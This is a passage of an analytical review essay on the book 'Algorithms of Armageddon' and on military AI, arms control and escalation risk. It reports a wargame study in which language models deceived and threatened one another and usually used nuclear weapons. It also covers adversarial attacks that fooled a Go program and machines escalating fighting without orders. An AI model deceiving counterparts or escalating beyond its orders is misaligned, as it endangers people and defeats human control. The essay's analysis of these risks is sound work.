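O'Flaherty thinks Galdorisi and Tangredi are right to stress that an enemy will try to fool AI or cut off its data, and that this is a particular danger once a large war has destroyed many of the sensors AI relies on. Batch also cites their warnings about hacking and AI's need for a constant supply of electricity. According to Singer's *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), Chinese forces are already practising such deception in wargames where opposing AI systems try to distort each other's picture of events.

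In chapter 10, the authors illustrate the weakness with another game, in which a human chess player suddenly brings out a checkerboard. They write that another person could adapt but that nobody has built an AI system that can, because AI has worked only where it had all the rules and complete information. That last claim was already too strong in 2024, since programs had beaten professionals at poker, in which players hide their cards. Today's general-purpose models have learned the rules of both chess and checkers and could easily switch between them.

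Galdorisi and Tangredi's argument about surprise by a clever opponent is better supported. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games with odd tactics that a decent amateur would have seen through. A military system could likewise pass every ordinary test and still have a weakness that an enemy finds first.

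When such a system kills the wrong people, someone has to answer for it. Galdorisi and Tangredi wrote in 2021 that people can hand decisions to a machine but "cannot escape responsibility" for what follows. They added that operators of highly autonomous systems often ask what the machine is doing and why, and that it's hard to see how such operators can be responsible for it. Canada accused Iran of blaming a few junior men for the Flight 752 disaster when their superiors had made it possible. A supervisor with three seconds to overrule a machine could be made a scapegoat just as easily.

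The book's chapter on the laws of war covers four rules. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. Distinction requires attackers to tell soldiers and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians. AI may help with distinction, which partly depends on recognizing people and objects. Proportionality is much harder to automate, because the military advantage of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on what the commander plans to do next.

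O'Flaherty writes that some of the book's statements on the law, which he doesn't list, did not match British teaching or interpretation. American military lawyers have long accepted attacks on economic assets that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports, while many allied governments read the law more narrowly. If allies share targeting software, one country's reading of the law could shape the targets another country's officers see.

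The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 has tested precaution. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one every minute and a half, but many people worked on the targets at once and may have prepared some long before. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

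Maven's role in choosing the school has not been established. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings, and Palantir, which makes the system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's assurance that a human makes the final decision. Keating thinks the outdated information that people apparently fed into the software, and the Pentagon leadership's impatience with military lawyers and rules of engagement, matter more than the software itself. If he is right, the children were killed even though a human was in the loop. Human approval protects civilians only if the person giving it has the time and the duty to check.

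### How a third world war might start

Chapters 9 and 10 move from mistakes in war to how a war might start. Gerstell gives the fullest description of that war, which opens with an "AI-initiated" mass missile attack by China on American naval forces in the Pacific. In one version the attack succeeds, and in another defensive AI defeats it. Ana P. writes that the authors use their scenarios to raise questions and don't claim to answer them. One question in chapter 10 is whether AI with very little information would still do better than a person who knows how limited his information is.

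"AI-initiated" could mean two things. China's leaders might decide on war and let AI choose the moment and direct the missiles, or a Chinese system might launch them when nobody had decided on war at all. It helps to separate three routes:

- **Deliberate attack:** a government starts a war because it expects to win.
- **Miscalculation:** neither government wants a war, but one misreads what the other is doing.
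- **Loss of control:** machines start or widen the fighting without an order.

The book seems to discuss deliberate attack in the most depth, which fits the authors' view that the main danger is people using AI against other people. The publisher's description mentions the possibility that humans could fail to control military AI. Miscalculation gets the least attention, and Ali complains that the book should have explored how automated weapons could escalate a crisis or war beyond what anyone intended.

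The two versions of the missile attack show how much of a gamble it would be. Analysts can count ships and warheads, but Singer points out that nobody can reliably estimate how well a rival's AI will work in battle. China's planners could not know beforehand which version would happen. That ought to make them cautious, but Singer fears that leaders will be overconfident, as they were before 1914, when many believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. Many people now believe the same of AI. If both governments do, each has a reason to strike first, even if the belief is false.

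Speed could also turn a crisis into a war that neither side chose. Keating borrows a comparison from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. In 2010, trading programs reacted to one another so quickly that American share prices fell by about 9% in minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Two fleets could escalate in the same way. If a Chinese drone came close to an American ship, the ship's system might switch on its targeting radar, and Chinese software might treat the radar as preparation for an attack. A stock exchange can halt trading and cancel bad trades, but rival navies have no common authority to stop the fighting, and the loss of a ship can't be reversed.

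### The missing nuclear weapons

Ali's most serious objection is that the book leaves out nuclear deterrence. The omission is strange for a book with Armageddon in its title. By Singer's figures, China has about 600 nuclear warheads and the United States about 3,700. Those weapons give China a strong reason not to attack the American fleet, and they would affect every decision after an attack. A scenario without them is little help in judging how the war would end.

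Ali also says the book avoids discussing the black box problem, the difficulty of knowing why an AI system gave a particular answer. Galdorisi and Tangredi had raised the problem in 2021. In discussing the book's subject, *Choice*, a review magazine for libraries, also said that advanced algorithms go beyond their programmers' understanding and produce unexpected results. In a nuclear crisis, a president would need to know why a system had predicted an attack.

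Recent wargames give some idea of how AI behaves in such a crisis. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Over 21 games, the models threatened, bargained with and deceived one another, and at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of them. These were mostly battlefield weapons, and all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered, though some reduced the violence.

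The result is alarming, but it is a poor guide to the chance of war, because there were few games, all the players were models, and no government has put a chatbot in charge of its missiles. It is better evidence against relying on these models for advice. Keating says other studies have also found models quicker than human players to recommend nuclear use. He wonders whether the models have absorbed too much Cold War strategic theory, since there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed sides for them to learn from.

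Singer argues that people remain much more likely than AI to start a nuclear war, because leaders won't give up the most important decision of their lives. American law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decision-making. Singer worries more about arms races, miscalculation and weapons that leave people less time to decide. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and respond, and manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut that to less than ten minutes.

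Singer is convincing about the launch order but less convincing about AI advice. He doubts that a leader would blindly follow a machine, yet a president could reject every recommendation from an AI system and still act on a false warning that AI had helped to produce. Keating raises another danger, which is awkward for Galdorisi and Tangredi because they want the United States to win the AI race. If AI gave the country an overwhelming advantage in conventional war, an enemy who expected to lose might use nuclear weapons sooner.

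## What the book recommends and how reviewers judged it

Galdorisi and Tangredi recommend a national dialogue on military AI, a direct and significant American effort to win the AI race, procurement rules that let small companies compete, and continued human oversight of lethal weapons. These recommendations are modest for a book that imagines a third world war, and only the procurement advice is specific about what the government should change.

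According to Gerstell, the authors also urge the public and policymakers to recognize five points:

1. AI makes tyranny more effective.
2. The world will not reach a consensus about AI.
3. Arms control treaties "cannot effectively constrain AI".
4. Silicon Valley is "somewhat ambivalent" about defence, and therefore about national security.
5. Without "a direct, significant effort", America will be beaten in military AI.

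Readers who accept all five have already agreed that the United States must race and that treaties are no alternative, which leaves them little to debate except how to race. The Naval Institute Press says the proposed dialogue is about the military's need for the latest AI-enabled technology, which also assumes that the need exists. Galdorisi and Tangredi seem to want a dialogue mainly to persuade people.

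The "direct, significant effort" remains vague. Ana P. thought the chapter calling for a national conversation was perhaps the clearest in the book, but wanted to know more about how the military and private industry could work together. The advice on procurement comes closest to answering this. Batch reports that startups with excellent AI often can't win Pentagon contracts because they can't meet compliance standards designed for large, established contractors. A company of twenty people may have the best program for spotting ships but be unable to afford the lawyers, accountants and long delays.

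Easier rules would probably help, but some existing rules are meant to ensure that a product works, and Project Maven's first software in Somalia didn't work.

Accounts of the fourth recommendation differ. Batch writes that the authors consider human oversight essential and would accept a human either in or on the loop. Kevin Boyce, writing in the US Army War College's *Book Reviews* (2025), says they recommend rapid adoption of AI together with investment in doctrine, openness with allies and "human in the loop safeguards". Boyce's version is much stricter because it would rule out automatic fire even against incoming missiles.

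### A treaty the authors want but don't believe in

Gerstell reports that Galdorisi and Tangredi would prefer a global treaty that limits first strikes with AI weapons and requires human control over lethal ones. He calls such a treaty laudable but unlikely, or at least distant. The proposal also seems to contradict the third of their five points.

Wanting the treaty is consistent with the second point, that the world won't agree to it. But the third point is about whether the treaty would work, and a treaty that constrained nobody wouldn't be worth wanting. On Galdorisi and Tangredi's view of China and Russia, it would do harm, because the United States would obey it and its rivals would not.

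A better answer is to separate the technology from its uses. Because so much AI is civilian software, no treaty can keep it away from armies, but a treaty might still forbid a particular use, such as letting a machine start a war. If Galdorisi and Tangredi mean this, their third point is much too broad.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, hold roughly this middle position. (Paul Scharre also endorsed *Algorithms of Armageddon*.) They think a total ban on military AI is unworkable but that governments might control some uses. They argue that success depends first on whether states want a limit, which they decide by weighing how useful a weapon is against how horrible it is. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet most states have given up only the chemical ones, because those are less useful. Limits on AI are therefore harder to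 achieve, since armed forces expect it to be very useful.

Success also depends on whether a limit is practical. The rule must be clear, states must be able to obey it and verify that others do, and it helps if few countries have to agree. Verification is the worst problem for AI. A drone that waits for permission can look exactly like one that doesn't. Inspectors could examine the software, but its owner could install a different version after they left. Devices that report every software change might help, though a routine update on the eve of a war could then look like cheating. A sailor can also switch the Navy's close-in gun from human approval to automatic fire without changing the software.

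Lamberth and Scharre therefore suggest rules about things outsiders can see. Governments worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all such drones, regardless of how advanced their software is. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, not just the nuclear-armed ones. Navies could also agree on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels. Limits on chips would be less useful here, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it.

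The treaty Gerstell describes does poorly by these standards. Other countries can often see who fired first but not whether a person gave the order, and compliance with a requirement for human control is even harder to check in peacetime.

The history of arms control is only slightly more encouraging than the third point suggests. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. In 1940, Britain and Germany were still holding back from bombing each other's cities when German aircraft hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides abandoned their restraint. One autonomous weapon firing in error could end an agreement on AI in the same way.

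On the other hand, the ban on blinding lasers has held, perhaps because armies did not yet rely on them. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions have also had some success without formal inspections, although five European countries that border Russia have recently left the land mine treaty. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars by the political scientist James Morrow, who found that states mostly followed the rules when they expected the enemy to retaliate in kind. If he is right, a ban can work despite imperfect inspections, provided that each side would suffer if the other side broke it too.

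Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue the third point much more fully. They argue that China would sign a treaty and cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. They add that the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, so inspectors would have nothing to count. They would rather deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them.

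Dodge and Hochberg make a strong point about inspection, but their historical example supports it less well. Germany's neighbours knew it was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act, which was a failure of enforcement rather than inspection. Dodge and Hochberg also think China wants a treaty because it is behind in AI and hopes to slow the leader down, whereas Galdorisi and Tangredi think America is losing. If Galdorisi and Tangredi were right, a treaty that slowed everyone would harm the United States less than Dodge and Hochberg fear.

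### What governments have done since 2024

Governments have made more progress towards a treaty than the authors suggest in their second point. Since 2024 a group of experts from many countries has met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also bans blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the group is to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons by consensus, without deciding beforehand what kind of instrument it will be.

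WILPF (2026), a women's peace organization, reports that the number of states wanting to begin negotiations on the group's draft text rose from just over 40 at the start of its March 2026 session to more than 70 by the end of the week. Stop Killer Robots (2025), which campaigns for a treaty, counted 156 states in favor of a General Assembly resolution asking the group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation". The United States and Russia voted against the resolution.

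The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair in a United Nations (2026) transcript. Turkey's representative, in another United Nations transcript, called the draft elements a solid basis for further work, under a mandate that the convention's Review Conference would set. Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference* listed that meeting for 16 to 20 November 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) had urged governments to use the conference to order negotiations on new law.

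An order of that kind only starts negotiations, and because the convention works by consensus, a single military power can block the result. The large majority in the General Assembly therefore does not ensure an agreement. Companies also make regulation difficult. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules.

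The United States and China have talked directly about AI, but most claims about what they agreed come from officials themselves. Axios reported in September 2026 that Washington had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

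Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Still, both governments now publicly favour roughly half of the treaty that Galdorisi and Tangredi are said to want. This shared position is worth having, but neither government can hold the other to it.

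The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* stresses that, besides "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic tests. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions that include supervised defences against missile attack. This is broadly the oversight Batch describes, but less than the human in the loop Boyce describes. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, write that the department is rapidly scaling up its use of AI, so the testers and reviewers will have much more work.

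Of the book's recommendations, the government has come closest to following those on procurement, although probably not because of the book. In April 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and more flexible contracts, and that November the Pentagon announced an overhaul of how it buys weapons. Both changes should help small companies. But the Pentagon's big AI contracts of July 2025 went to Google and three other companies that could already afford the legal work of government contracting.

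### The reviews

Reviewers liked the book. Seven of them, writing for quite different readers, reached these verdicts:

| Reviewer | Post or outlet, with date where known | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gerstell | Former general counsel of the National Security Agency | "Excellent", with the top rating of four trench coats |
| New York Journal of Books | Online book review | "An excellent primer" |
| O'Flaherty | *The Naval Review*, 21 March 2025 | "Thoroughly recommended", despite doubts about some legal claims |
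| Batch | Australian Army Research Centre | "Highly recommended", especially for those who shape strategy |
| Boyce, US Army War College | Director of the college's Futures Lab, 16 September 2025 | "Essential reading", with two blind spots |
| Ana P. | CIA analyst, March 2026 | Absorbing and accessible, but tries to cover too much |
| Ali | Research assistant at a think tank in Islamabad | "An excellent entry point", but short on depth |

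The reviewers agree most that the book explains its subject clearly. Ali praises Galdorisi and Tangredi for avoiding jargon without dropping important concepts, and Gerstell found the book surprisingly readable for such a technical subject.

Reviewers differ on who should read the book. Boyce recommends it to senior officials and strategists, while Ali thinks it suits beginners and refers better-informed readers to James Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* and George Takach's *Cold War 2.0*. Ana P. thinks it will serve both groups but found some chapters "chaotic and disjointed". These complaints arise because the book fits the history of AI, two foreign powers, the laws of war and a world war into about 225 pages. Ali wanted a chapter on military doctrine and a discussion of nuclear deterrence, and Ana P. wanted more on how America's allies approach AI. The gap on allies is serious because the United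 States would probably want their ships and bases in a Pacific war.

The book's explanatory chapters seem fair, but its five points are advocacy. Gerstell thinks the book gives an impartial picture, though he also finds it ambivalent because it warns that military AI is dangerous and then demands more of it. New York Journal of Books credits the authors with examining automatic weapons release from all sides but calls their picture of American policy alarming.

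Boyce says the book has two blind spots: cyberattacks on the power grids and data centers that AI needs, and insiders who pass talent and secrets to Beijing. Batch says Galdorisi and Tangredi mention hacking and the need for electricity, so Boyce's first complaint is probably that they give these too little attention. Boyce also believes that events have supported the book, citing reports of Chinese and Russian cooperation on military AI and China's nuclear modernization. Neither shows that the United States is behind, and nuclear modernization is odd support for a book that Ali criticizes for leaving out nuclear deterrence.

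The reviewers mostly accepted the claim that America is losing the AI race without testing it. The review in New York Journal of Books repeats that America is "likely falling behind", but gives no figures. Gerstell ends by urging Americans to "preserve our dominance", which suggests that he doesn't think they have lost it. He also took comfort from President Biden's new executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked in January 2025. None of the seven reviews appeared in a journal of computing or arms control, where reviewers would have examined the claims about the race and about treaties more closely. The library magazine *Choice* recommended the book too. The authors fear that other people will use AI to control us, and the *Choice* reviewer added that "we can also use AI to fool ourselves".

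The advance endorsements deserve less weight, because publishers collect them to sell books. The Naval Institute Press prints them alongside extracts from reviews, which makes the two easy to confuse. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, wrote that everyone should read the book. John Lehman, a former secretary of the Navy, called its findings "right on the mark", and Frank Hoffman of the National Defense University found it "scrupulously balanced". Robert Work was more careful in his foreword. RMN quotes him as sharing the authors' concern about humans using AI to control other humans but not agreeing with all their conclusions.

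### The authors since 2024

Neither author appears to have published a reply to the reviewers, and their position has changed little. In *Uncrewed Maritime Vessels Must Leverage AI-Technologies*, Galdorisi (2025) calls for more autonomy at sea, mainly to save money. The Navy plans a fleet of 350 crewed ships and 150 uncrewed vessels, partly because a new destroyer costs $2.2 billion. Uncrewed vessels are much cheaper to buy, but each can still need several operators. Galdorisi wants one operator to control several boats that communicate with one another. He cites a Devil Ray speedboat that made a 150-mile round trip from San Diego by itself and dropped two objects on the way.

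That is very different from firing a missile. But an operator with six boats can't watch each one closely, so if the boats carried weapons, part of the savings would come from reducing human oversight.

CDR Salamander (2026) reported in *Sam Takes the Helm at the Naval War College Review* that Tangredi has become the journal's editor in chief. Its spring 2026 issue opens with an article on AI, mass and deception, and includes another on protecting naval AI from cyberattack, the subject that Boyce found neglected. However, an editor's choice of articles is only weak evidence of his own views.

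Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert* reports his public argument that uncrewed systems will need to make lethal decisions in wartime without direct human input. He made this argument in October 2023 or later, possibly before the book came out, so it may not reflect a change of mind. Either way, it is hard to reconcile with a treaty requiring human control.

Defense Daily's *Navy Experts Outline AI Challenges* lists his worries about deception, incomplete data and the need to audit how developers build AI. GovCIO Media's *Navy Academics* quotes him asking whether a system at some point stops giving useful answers as data runs short. He also warned that an opponent might have written some of the open-source code in American systems. These concerns continue those in his 2021 prize essay. They also count against his view of lethal decisions, because a drone is most likely to lose contact with its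 operator when the enemy is jamming and deceiving it, which is also when its own data is least reliable.
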